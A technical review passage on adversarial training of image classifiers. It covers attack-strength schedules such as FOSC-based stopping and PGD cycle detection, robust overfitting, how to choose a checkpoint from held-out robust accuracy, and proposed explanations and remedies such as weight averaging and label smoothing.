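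The training loss is nearly useless for tracking progress in such a run, because the attack keeps most images close to ρ however robust the model is. The budget needed to reach ρ is a better measure, since it grows as the model becomes harder to fool.

### Stopping by the first-order stationary condition

Misclassification and loss both describe the model's response to an attack. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how close the attack was to finishing its search. Their measure is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

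```
c(x_k) = max over allowed x of ⟨x − x_k, g⟩
       = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x_k − x_0, g⟩
```

Here x_0 is the original image, x_k is the attack's current point and g is the gradient of the loss at x_k. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. FOSC estimates how much the loss could still rise within the budget if the gradient stayed the same.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, the budget is 0.03 and the gradient of the loss is (2, −1). If the attack has so far changed the image by (0.03, 0.01), FOSC is 0.03 × 3 − (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.04. The change to the first value is already at the limit that most increases the loss, so the remaining 0.04 would come from moving the change to the second value from +0.01 to −0.03.

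FOSC is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every value with a non-zero gradient has already been moved as far as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss. More PGD steps then won't raise the loss. But a different perturbation within the budget may give a higher loss, and a model with masked gradients can have a FOSC of zero on an image that another attack would cause it to misclassify. A low FOSC is therefore evidence that PGD has converged, but not that the model is robust.

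When Wang and colleagues trained models with different step sizes, FOSC tracked robustness better than the training loss did. The more robust models had more training examples with FOSC near zero, while the distributions of the training loss were almost identical.

The timing of strong attacks also mattered. At epoch 10 of 120, ten-step PGD reached much lower FOSC values than at epochs 60 and 100, which suggested to Wang and colleagues that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on. They tested this by replacing PGD with one-step FGSM for the first 20 epochs. The final model was more robust, and late in training over 35% of examples had FOSC below 0.1, compared with under 30% when PGD was used throughout.

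They therefore lowered the FOSC threshold gradually:

```
c_t = max( c_max · (1 − t/T'), 0 )
```

For CIFAR-10, c_max was 0.5 and T' was 100. At epoch 50, the attack on an image stopped when FOSC fell below the threshold c_t, then 0.25, or after ten steps. From epoch 100, the threshold was zero. The paper's pseudocode reverses the comparison with c_t, so an implementation should follow the text.

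Their theory gives a reason for strong attacks late in training. If the attack always reaches a FOSC of at most δ, the average squared gradient of the training objective over T updates is at most:

```
4σ · √(L·Δ/T)  +  2 · L_θx² · δ / μ
```

Here σ measures the noise in the updates, Δ is the possible improvement in the objective, and L, L_θx and μ describe the shape of the loss. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not, so longer training can't make up for an attack that stops well short of the maximum loss. The proof assumes that the loss has a single peak within the budget, which often isn't true of deep networks.

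On a small CIFAR-10 network, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.0% to 42.4%. On a wide network, it beat Mądry and colleagues' published model by 2.9 points under PGD but by only 0.5 points under a Carlini–Wagner attack, and its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower. Ye and colleagues found even less benefit. Compared with ten-step PGD, the schedule gained 0.4 points under 20-step PGD, lost 4 points under Carlini–Wagner and took 13% longer. There is a stronger case for using weak early attacks to save computation, provided the method actually shortens the attack.

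### Ending PGD when it repeats itself

PGD with a fixed step size often ends up moving back and forth. Suppose the loss peaks when a pixel is 5 brightness levels above its original value, and PGD changes it by 2 levels at a time. The pixel rises to 2, 4 and then 6 levels above the original, then alternates between 4 and 6. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found such cycles at the edge of the budget and ended the attack when they detected one.

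The method stores a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and stops when one recurs. PGD without momentum or fresh randomness always takes the same step from the same point, so after the first repeat it only revisits perturbations it has already tried. The model has already classified the image correctly under all of them, so more steps can't change the result, and robust accuracy is the same as after the full run. The guarantee doesn't hold if the model adds new random noise at each step.

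Doldo and colleagues tested cycle detection on 12 defended models, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. It removed 42% to 92% of the steps on ImageNet and 46% to 96% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it removed over 95% for two models and under 2% for two others. Robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection for every model. These accuracies are only PGD's estimates, though, and on CIFAR-100 they differed by up to 7 points from the benchmark results of a stronger group of attacks.

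They suggest the method could also speed up adversarial training. The saving would probably be small with ten-step attacks, because the median run on images that resisted the attack lasted at least 33 steps for every model. Stopping at a repeat can also return a different point in the cycle than the full run would have, which matters for training but not for measuring robustness. The method is most useful for long validation attacks.

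### Adding attack steps during training

Ye and colleagues' method, Amata, increases the number of attack steps K along a straight line and shrinks the steps to match:

```
K_t = K_min + (K_max − K_min) · t/T        α_t = τ / K_t
```

Here t is the current epoch, T the total number of epochs and τ the total distance that the steps can cover. On CIFAR-10, the attack went from two steps of 10/255 towards ten steps of 2/255. Training took 4.0 hours, compared with 6.4 for constant ten-step PGD. Clean accuracy was 85.5% with the changing attack and 85.3% with the constant one, and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 47.6% and 47.3% respectively. The longer attacks later in training were necessary, because using two steps throughout took only 1.9 hours but lowered robust accuracy to 31.7%.

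Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training (DEAT), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses each batch several times in a row and updates both the perturbation and the weights on every pass. It starts with one pass and adds more under one of three rules:

- Add a pass every three epochs.
- Add a pass whenever training accuracy exceeds 40%. This threshold had to drop to 20% for CIFAR-100.
- Add a pass when the total size of the input gradients exceeds a threshold, first set in the second epoch and reset after each increase.

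The gradient rule needs almost no extra computation and no accuracy target. A large gradient suggests that the attack stopped before reaching a peak in the loss, but the gradient can also be large when the attack has finished at the edge of the perturbation budget. FOSC accounts for this case, unlike the plain gradient size.

In a 50-epoch comparison on CIFAR-10, training took 101 minutes using DEAT with the gradient rule and 159 minutes using seven-step PGD. DEAT's clean accuracy was 4.5 points higher, but its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 1.2 points lower. Using the same rule to control the number of steps in ordinary PGD training cut training time by 9% without reducing robustness. With MART, the rule cut training time to about a third, but accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 54.2% to 49.0%.

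### Delaying the attacks

Gupta, Dube and Verma, in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, start training without attacks. They tested a finished model on adversarial examples made against its earlier checkpoints, and it handled the earliest ones almost as well as clean images. Those examples had taken a lot of compute to make and had probably taught the final model little.

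One method trains on clean images until the training loss is within a set percentage of its average over the preceding epochs, then switches to adversarial training with ten-step PGD. For a wide CIFAR-10 network, this cut training from 14.7 to 7.8 hours. Clean accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.9%, and robust accuracy from 48.5% to 49.7%. Switching between epochs 55 and 85 worked well, but switching at epoch 102 or 120, after the first cut in the learning rate, gave worse results on both clean and attacked images.

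With early stopping added, training took 4.1 hours and robust accuracy reached 53.6%. The stopping rule ended training after the first learning-rate cut, once the loss on clean test images was within 5% of its average over the previous five epochs. The 53.6% may be slightly too high because the same test images were used to decide when to stop and to measure robust accuracy.

If training begins without attacks, robust accuracy on the validation set stays near zero until they are introduced. It then climbs quickly, while the training loss jumps. A stopping rule that waits a fixed number of epochs for an improvement could end the run before the first attack, so it should start counting only after the attacks begin.

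### Raising the budget

A schedule can also increase ε. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) that training MNIST networks from random weights could not reduce the adversarial training loss when ε was above about 0.35. Their iterative adversarial training starts with ε at zero and raises it by 0.01 per epoch. It stops at the first large, sudden increase in the training loss, which they identified from a plot, not with a numerical threshold.

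A model trained up to a budget of 0.4 in this way had 98% clean accuracy and 91% robust accuracy at that budget. A model trained the ordinary way at 0.3 had the same clean accuracy but only 15% robust accuracy at 0.4. At 0.3, the first model had 95% robust accuracy and the second had 91%.

A jump in the loss suggests that the network can no longer fit the attacked images, but if the loss doesn't jump, the attack may just be too weak. Shaeiri and colleagues showed this with a separate model, trained first with a budget of 0.3 and then with 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet the model had 80% accuracy against the kind of PGD used in training. Smaller steps and a longer run lowered its accuracy to 30%, and PGD with the actual gradient instead of its sign lowered it to below 20%. When they trained with a more careful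 attack, the final training loss was 1.2 instead of 0.6.

The rising budget also makes training accuracy hard to compare between epochs. A model whose accuracy drops from 60% at 4/255 to 50% at 8/255 could have become much more robust. Validation should use the final target budget throughout, or measure the minimal perturbation that causes a misclassification, which doesn't depend on the schedule.

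The scheme did not work on CIFAR-10. Shaeiri and colleagues tried linear, exponential and other schedules, and report that the models either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. Increasing the attack budget just once worked somewhat better. A model trained at 8/255 and then for five more epochs at 16/255 had 32% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 18% for a model trained only at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 75% instead of 87%. When the budget was increased to 32/255, clean accuracy was only 33%.

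## Choosing a checkpoint when robustness peaks before training ends

Even when the attack and the budget stay fixed, robust accuracy on new images tends to peak partway through an adversarial training run and then fall, so the last checkpoint is often not the most robust one. A team that saves its checkpoints can go back to the peak if its measurements are accurate enough to find it.

### The discovery of robust overfitting

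Practitioners commonly train deep networks for as long as possible. This rarely does harm in ordinary training, because test error usually keeps falling even after the network fits its training images perfectly. Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training does not follow this pattern. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide network, ten-step PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150.

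Robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first learning-rate drop, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs. The problem did not show up in robust training error, which kept falling, or in clean test error, which improved slightly from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end.

The same thing happened on every data set they tried, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

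| Data | Norm and budget | Best robust error | Robust error at the end | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
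| ImageNet | ℓ2, probably 3 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows come from published models that Rice and colleagues trained further. The ℓ∞ model's robust error started at 66.4% and fell to 62.7% before rising. The error varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs, so the 85.5% is a rough figure. For the ℓ2 model, the paper gives three different budgets (76/255, 128/255 and 3). The attack took seven steps of length 0.5, which makes sense only with a budget of 3.

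*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 runs with ℓ∞ perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and finds that robust overfitting is less pronounced at the smallest budget.

### How early stopping erased an apparent advance

The discovery changed how researchers compared training methods. TRADES was reported to have a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many saw as a substantial improvement over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the published TRADES code for a full training schedule, robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint but 50.6% at the end. The best checkpoint from plain PGD training, with the same type of network and the same 20-step attack, had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the reported TRADES result.

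TRADES benefited from early stopping, though no one had presented it as part of the method. Its published code lowered the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped training after epoch 76, almost exactly where robustness peaked. Much of its lead over PGD training therefore came from comparing a TRADES model near its peak with a PGD model well past its own. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of nearly all recent improvements on PGD training.

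Many later papers report both the best and the last checkpoint, which makes this kind of mistake easier to spot. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does so for several methods. Its own method, BETA-AT, is about as robust as the others at the best checkpoint but clearly more robust at the last one, because it hardly overfits. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports both. Its ImageNet network trained with the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) classified 20.2% of images correctly under attacks in all three norms at its best checkpoint and 7.8% at the end.

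### Learning rates, network width and regularisation

Since robustness peaked just after the learning rate dropped, Rice and colleagues suspected that the schedule caused the overfitting. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with four smoother schedules: many small reductions, a linear decline, a cosine curve, and a cycle that rises and then falls. Robust overfitting occurred with all of them, and none produced a checkpoint as robust as the best one from the original schedule. The sudden drop seems to create the unusually good checkpoint as well as precede the decline, but overfitting can occur without it. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robust error against ℓ2 attacks began to rise after epoch 9, long before any drop.

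Adjusting the original learning rate schedule brought little or no improvement. The original schedule's best robust error on ResNet-18 was 46.7%. Moving the first drop to between epochs 60 and 90 gave 46.9% to 47.4%. Dropping the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 gave 46.0%, and dropping it only to 0.05 gave 49.3%. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the improvement with 0.006 could be chance, but the higher error with 0.05 probably isn't.

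A short schedule can also end training close to peak robustness. With FGSM training and a cyclic learning rate, a 50-epoch run ended at 53.2% robust error, while the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with the stepped schedule had 53.7%. This works only if the run is long enough to avoid undertraining and short enough to avoid overfitting.

Wider networks were more robust but still overfitted. Doubling the width of the main CIFAR-10 network lowered its best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. A team that uses a wider network therefore still needs to choose a checkpoint.

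Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting on ResNet-18. These included penalties on large weights, cutout (which hides a random square of each training image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). In the first row, the final model is the checkpoint that scored best on held-out images:

| Method | Robust error of final model | Best checkpoint on test images |
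|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| ℓ1 penalty on weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| ℓ2 penalty on weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra images with machine-made labels | 47.1% | 40.2% |

The paper lists the difference for the ℓ2 penalty as 55.2 points, a misprint for 8.8. A second table lists the method's final error as 51.4%, but the 8.8-point difference in that table fits only a final error of 55.2%.

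Training to the end with any of the remedies did no better than stopping early. Penalties strong enough to remove the overfitting made the network less robust overall, and weaker ones didn't remove it. Adding the penalties, cutout or mixup to early stopping gained at most 0.4 points. Only the extra images brought a large gain, and they still required choosing a checkpoint, because robust error varied by almost 10 points between epochs late in training.

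### A procedure for finding the peak

Most of the "best" figures above come from checking every checkpoint on the test images, which a team can't do if it wants an unbiased final score. Rice and colleagues therefore repeated the ResNet-18 run with 1,000 of the 50,000 training images held out. The checkpoint that did best on those images had 46.9% robust error on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set.

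The whole procedure looks like this:

```
hold out at least 1,000 images; fix the attack's settings and random starts
for each epoch:
    train on the remaining images
    r ← robust accuracy on the held-out images under the validation attack
    save the checkpoint together with r
attack the few checkpoints with the highest r again, with a stronger attack
keep the one that does best
run the test attack once, on the test images
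```

Attacking 1,000 held-out images with ten-step PGD after each epoch adds only about 2% to the compute for an epoch that attacks 49,000 training images the same way. Checking less often saves little compute and risks missing a short peak. Robust accuracy can also collapse quickly when training with one-step attacks leads to catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a fall from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

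Brooks and colleagues follow much the same procedure. They attack the validation images with PGD after every epoch to decide when to stop, then test the finished models with AutoAttack and a stronger version of PGD.

Finishing the planned run and then choosing a checkpoint is safer than letting the validation score end the run. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Don't stop me now*, using ordinary training without attacks. For each run, they measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy fell short of the best in the full run. On 26 tabular data sets, with the standard cross-entropy loss and validation accuracy as the criterion, the worst 5% of runs fell short by at least 10.4% when they chose from the full run, and by at least 19.8% when they ended training after 20 epochs without improvement. On images, the corresponding figures were 1.8% and 3.0%.

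With a stepped learning rate, early stopping can end adversarial training too soon, because the best checkpoint often appears only after the first learning rate drop. If patience runs out at epoch 80 and the drop comes at epoch 100, the run ends before robustness peaks. A team that needs to save compute can start counting patience at the first drop and still skip most of the epochs in which robustness declines.

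### How many images the choice needs

With 1,000 held-out images and a true robust error of 47%, the standard error of the measured error is:

```
√( 0.47 × 0.53 / 1000 ) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points
```

That is accurate enough to distinguish the peak from the end of a run that loses 8 points, but it seems too coarse for choosing between neighbouring epochs. A simple worst-case bound makes the problem look even more serious. *NADS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, proves that if the validation loss is within ε of the true loss at every checkpoint, the chosen checkpoint is within 2ε of the best. The same argument works for robust error:

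1. The chosen checkpoint's true error is at most ε above its validation error.
2. Its validation error is no higher than that of the truly best checkpoint, or the team would have chosen the other one.
3. The best checkpoint's validation error is at most ε above its true error.

By a cautious calculation, ε must be about 5.8 points for us to be 95% sure that the measurements of all 200 checkpoints are within ε of the true values. The bound then allows the chosen checkpoint to be 11.6 points worse than the best, which is more than the whole loss from overfitting on CIFAR-10. In practice, Rice and colleagues lost only 0.2 points.

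The bound is so loose because it assumes that the validation set could flatter one checkpoint and penalize the other. In practice, as with distances compared between rounds, using the same images for both cancels most of the error. Only images on which two checkpoints differ affect the comparison. Let b be the share of images that only checkpoint A gets wrong, and c the share that only checkpoint B gets wrong. The difference in robust error is b − c, and its standard error is:

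```
√( ( b + c − (b − c)² ) / n )
```

Suppose b is 3.5% and c is 2.5%, so that A's error is one point higher. If both checkpoints are tested on the same 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 points. It would be 2.2 points if each were tested on a different 1,000. For a one-point difference to equal two standard errors, the team would need about 2,400 shared images, or about 20,000 separate images for each checkpoint.

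Even so, the chosen checkpoint's score is usually a little too high on the data used to choose it. If ten checkpoints are equally robust and each pair differs on 6% of 1,000 images, the winner's validation accuracy will be about 0.8 points too high on average. Choosing on the test images leaves this selection bias in the final result, so the "best" figures of Rice and colleagues are slightly too high. With 10,000 images, however, the bias in this example is below 0.3 points, far too small to explain a gap of 8 points.

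### Which score to use

A weak validation attack can still identify a good checkpoint if it ranks the checkpoints correctly. In *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023), the ResNet-18 checkpoint selected with ten-step PGD on validation images had 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.5% for the last one. But for a wide network trained with the paper's own method, which recombines weights from earlier in training, the checkpoint selected the same way had 52.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the last one had 53.9%. Retesting the leading checkpoints and the last one with a stronger attack could have caught this mistake.

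The norm of the validation attack can matter more than its strength. Yan and colleagues chose every "best" checkpoint by its ℓ∞ robustness on a small validation subset, even for networks trained on attacks in other norms. For one wide network trained on ℓ1 attacks, this gave a strange result:

| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Best" | 47.6% | 19.4% | 37.0% | 33.3% |
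| Last | 83.9% | 16.8% | 58.0% | 51.0% |

The choice raised robustness to ℓ∞ attacks by 2.6 points but lowered robustness to ℓ1 attacks, the norm used in training, by 17.7 points. Clean accuracy fell by 36 points.

Tracking accuracy under only one norm can also miss a collapse under another. When Yan and colleagues trained a larger network on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks with Muon, a newer optimiser, ℓ∞ accuracy fell only from 40.0% at the best checkpoint to 37.9% at the last, while ℓ1 accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. They acknowledge that their way of choosing checkpoints may introduce bias. For training on several norms, they recommend choosing the checkpoint by the share of validation images that the model classifies correctly under all the attacks.

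The validation score should normally be robust accuracy rather than the loss on attacked images, though the evidence for this comes from ordinary training. Apicella and colleagues trained image classifiers with cross-entropy and chose a checkpoint from the full run. In the worst 5% of runs, the shortfall in test accuracy was at least 18.3% when they chose by validation loss, compared with 1.8% when they chose by validation accuracy. One likely reason is that a few images with extremely high losses can raise the average loss even while accuracy improves.

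An earlier checkpoint often has lower clean accuracy. In the ResNet-18 example with AutoAttack, stopping early raised robust accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points, from 84.4% to 81.3%, which many teams would accept. The tradeoff was much worse for a ResNet-18 that Yan and colleagues trained with Muon on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Its best checkpoint was only 1.4 points more accurate than its last against attacks in all three norms, but had 77.5% clean accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the last. The last checkpoint made about a third fewer mistakes on clean images, and requiring at least 80% clean accuracy would have ruled out the earlier one. On ImageNet, however, Rice and colleagues found that clean error also rose as training continued, from 37.0% to 50.5% in the ℓ∞ run, so stopping early did not reduce clean accuracy.

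### When the best checkpoint is still worse than ordinary training

Choosing a checkpoint can't help much if adversarial training is the wrong method for the data. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) studied attacks that remove information about the class, such as by covering or blurring the object. In one of their data sets, Waterbirds, the model has to classify birds pasted onto random backgrounds as water birds or land birds. The attack darkens or brightens only the bird.

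Clarysse and colleagues found that, with only 20 training images, adversarial training produced higher robust error than ordinary training. The gap narrowed when they stopped both kinds of training at the epoch with the lowest robust error on held-out images, but average robust error was still 33.5% with adversarial training and 29.1% with ordinary training. With more than about 200 training images, adversarial training did better.

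They explain the result with a linear model in which one feature determines the class and many others are pure noise. The useful feature equals r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the attack can shift it by up to ε. When there are fewer training examples than noise features, training gives the useful feature a weight of r − 2ε, on a scale where the noise weights don't depend on ε. With r = 12, raising the training budget ε from 0 to 4 reduces the useful weight from 12 to 4. The model becomes less sensitive to the attack but relies more on noise and makes more mistakes on clean inputs. In this setting the extra mistakes outweigh the gain, so robust error rises with the training budget.

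Every checkpoint from an adversarial run may be worse than a model trained without attacks, and the run's validation curve alone can't show this. With little data, a team should also train such a model, choose its checkpoint by the same robust validation score, and use that checkpoint if it scores higher.

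## Why robust overfitting happens and what allows longer training

Saving the best checkpoint limits the damage from robust overfitting, but it wastes every epoch after robustness peaks. Understanding why robustness declines might help a team prevent it and use those epochs to improve the model. Researchers have proposed several causes, which suggest different remedies.

### Memorizing the labels of hard images

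Classifiers usually train on one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 100% and every other class 0%. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that these labels are too confident for some attacked images, because an attack can make an image near the boundary between two classes ambiguous. In their account, the network learns the easier images first. After the learning rate drops, it also memorizes the hard ones with their overconfident labels, and robust accuracy on new images starts to fall.

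Their runs with small perturbation budgets, which should leave fewer images ambiguous, showed no robust overfitting. They also found that the same images are hard for different networks. They trained two networks from different random initializations and ranked the training images by each network's adversarial loss. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, which means that for about 92% of image pairs, both networks had the higher loss on the same image.

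Networks also have ample capacity to memorize. When Dong and colleagues gave every training image a random label, training with TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images, although plain PGD training failed to converge.

### Fitting easy images too closely

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, removed some images from training to find which ones cause robust overfitting. Removing images with a small adversarial loss throughout the run prevented overfitting, but removing images with a large loss at epoch 100, just before the usual decline in robust accuracy, did not. They concluded that overfitting comes from images that the network still classifies easily after the attack.

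Yu and colleagues separated the images whose loss was already small before the first learning-rate drop from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. The network may well have memorized an image that is hard at epoch 90 and has a tiny loss at epoch 150, so the two explanations partly describe the same images at different times.

Removing small-loss images also acts as a stopping rule for individual images, because the network can't keep fitting an image once its loss is below the threshold. The experiment may therefore show that fitting any image too closely is harmful, whether or not the image was easy to begin with.

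The explanations still conflict over the hardest images. If memorizing them causes the decline, removing them at epoch 100 should have helped. However, Dong and colleagues reduced overfitting by filtering images with co-teaching, in which two networks select training images for each other. This shrank the drop in AutoAttack accuracy between the best and final checkpoints from 5.9 points to 1.1.

### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

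Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, define hard images more strictly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods with ten random starts each, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With a much larger network, WRN-34-10, the number fell to 1,559, so whether an image is learnable depends partly on the network.

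They then built training sets in which 0% to 20% of the images came from this unlearnable group. Robust test accuracy declined more during PGD training when that share was larger, which supports the memorization account.

Their theory describes a two-layer network that cannot represent the feature that identifies the unlearnable images. If the training set contains no such images, the network learns the useful feature and its robust error on new data approaches zero. If it contains a few, they keep producing gradients after the network has learned the other images. The network eventually fits them by memorizing random noise, which an attacker can exploit. Robust error is then at least about 50%. In this model, robustness peaks after the network learns the useful feature and before it memorizes the noise.

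More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a related result for models that predict a number from noisy data:

```
robust test loss − robust training loss  ≥  σ² − ( √R + K·ρ )²
```

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, R is the training loss without an attack, K is the model's steepest slope and ρ is the perturbation budget. Test loss can't fall below the noise level, so a smooth model whose training loss is below that level must have a gap. If σ² is 0.04, R is 0.01 and K·ρ is 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0175. The result doesn't predict the epoch at which robustness peaks.

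### Losing features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that a network stops using features shared between classes when it overfits. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels help to distinguish them from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. But wheels on a car also raise its score for "truck", which a one-hot label penalizes. Early in training, shared features lower the loss. Once the loss is small, the network can lower it further by relying on features found in only one class, and robustness falls.

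*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* measures how much each feature contributes to the score of each class. It compares these contributions for every pair of classes and adds up the positive similarities, so ten classes can have a total of at most 90. At a budget of 8/255, the best checkpoint came at epoch 108 of 200:

| Budget | Similarity, best | Similarity, last | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
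|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

This could explain why overfitting is milder at very large budgets, since a network that learns fewer shared features has fewer to lose. The table shows only that similarity and robustness fall together, so it is weaker evidence of a cause than the experiments that removed or added images. A simple three-class model gives some theoretical support. In this model, adversarial training above a certain budget gives the shared features no weight, even though using them would make the classifier more robust.

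### Sharp loss surfaces and unstable training

Other explanations concern the weights. A loss surface is sharp where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. The surfaces for training and test images differ slightly, so weights at the bottom of a narrow valley in the training surface may lie on a steep slope of the test surface. Dong and colleagues compared four measures of network complexity, using models that included some trained on random labels. Flatness with respect to the weights most reliably predicted the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. A lower learning rate could let the weights settle into a narrower valley, which would fit the decline in robustness after a learning-rate drop, but sharpness alone doesn't predict when robustness peaks.

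Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, ask how much the trained model would change if one training image were different. If the answer is "very little", its average loss on new data must be close to its training loss. Adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training because a tiny change in the weights can make the worst perturbation jump to a different point, which also makes the gradient jump. For a convex loss and small enough learning rates, they prove:

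```
expected gap  ≤  G · ( 2·H·ε + 2·G/n ) · S
```

G bounds how fast the loss changes with the weights, and H bounds how fast the loss's gradient changes with the input. n is the number of training images, and S is the sum of the learning rates over all updates. More data shrinks the term with n but does not change the term with ε.

Longer training also brings the weights closer to the optimum. With a constant learning rate, the paper bounds the remaining error from this source by D²/S plus a constant, where D measures how far the weights have to move. The sum of the two bounds is smallest at:

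```
S* = D / √( 2·G·H·ε + 2·G²/n )
```

With plenty of data, doubling the budget therefore shortens the best training time by about 30%. This is the most specific prediction from any of these explanations, but it comes from worst-case bounds and doesn't explain the milder overfitting at 16/255. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that this kind of stability ignores the data distribution, so the bound is the same for easy and hard images.

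### Averaging or perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network. After each update, the copy's weights become τ times their old values plus 1 − τ times the trained network's new weights. τ is typically close to 1, so the copy changes slowly. Xiao and colleagues show theoretically that weight averaging, early stopping and a cyclic learning rate all make training more stable.

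Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, also use the averaged copy during training. Their method adds a penalty that pulls the network towards the copy, then moves the copy part of the way towards the network. They prove that this removes the ε term from the bound, and robust overfitting was milder in their experiments.

Weight averaging alone does not reliably prevent robust overfitting. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses it in its standard recipe, but without extra images, AutoAttack accuracy still fell from 54.6% at epoch 86 to 44.9% at epoch 400. On SVHN, *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* reports 40.2% with weight averaging and 45.7% with early stopping.

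Adversarial weight perturbation aims for a flatter loss surface:

1. Attack the images as usual.
2. Find a small change to the weights that raises the loss on those images.
3. Compute the training gradient at the changed weights, and apply it to the original ones.

Training then favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. On CIFAR-10 this gave 49.7% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 47.4% for early stopping.

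Yu and colleagues' method, MLCAT, chooses the change in the weights using only images with a small loss, which on CIFAR-10 means below 1.5. This version ended training with 50.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.1% for ordinary adversarial training.

Another version of MLCAT shows how a validation curve can mislead. This version scales up the loss of easy images to 1.5 instead of perturbing the weights. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 56.9% at both the best and the last checkpoint, so there appeared to be no overfitting. Under AutoAttack, however, the best checkpoint had 28.1% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training.

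### Softer labels and less confident teachers

Label smoothing moves a fixed share of the label's probability from the correct class to the others, whether the image is hard or easy. Temporal ensembling, which Dong and colleagues propose, adapts to each image. It keeps a running average of the network's past predictions and penalizes predictions on the attacked image that are far from that average. If past predictions for a hard image were uncertain, the penalty discourages the network from fitting the image's one-hot label with high confidence.

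Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, combined temporal ensembling with MLCAT's weight perturbation because the two remedies come from seemingly opposite explanations of overfitting. AutoAttack accuracy at the end of CIFAR-10 training was 42.6% with neither, 49.0% with temporal ensembling, 50.0% with weight perturbation and 50.5% with both. Combining them gave no clear extra gain, which suggests that they largely address the same problem.

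Timing matters for temporal ensembling. Hameed and Buesser found that it did not help on SVHN, because the network had already fitted the training images with high confidence when the penalty began, near the first learning-rate drop. Dong and colleagues used a different learning-rate schedule on SVHN, and temporal ensembling raised their final accuracy from 38.2% to 50.6%.

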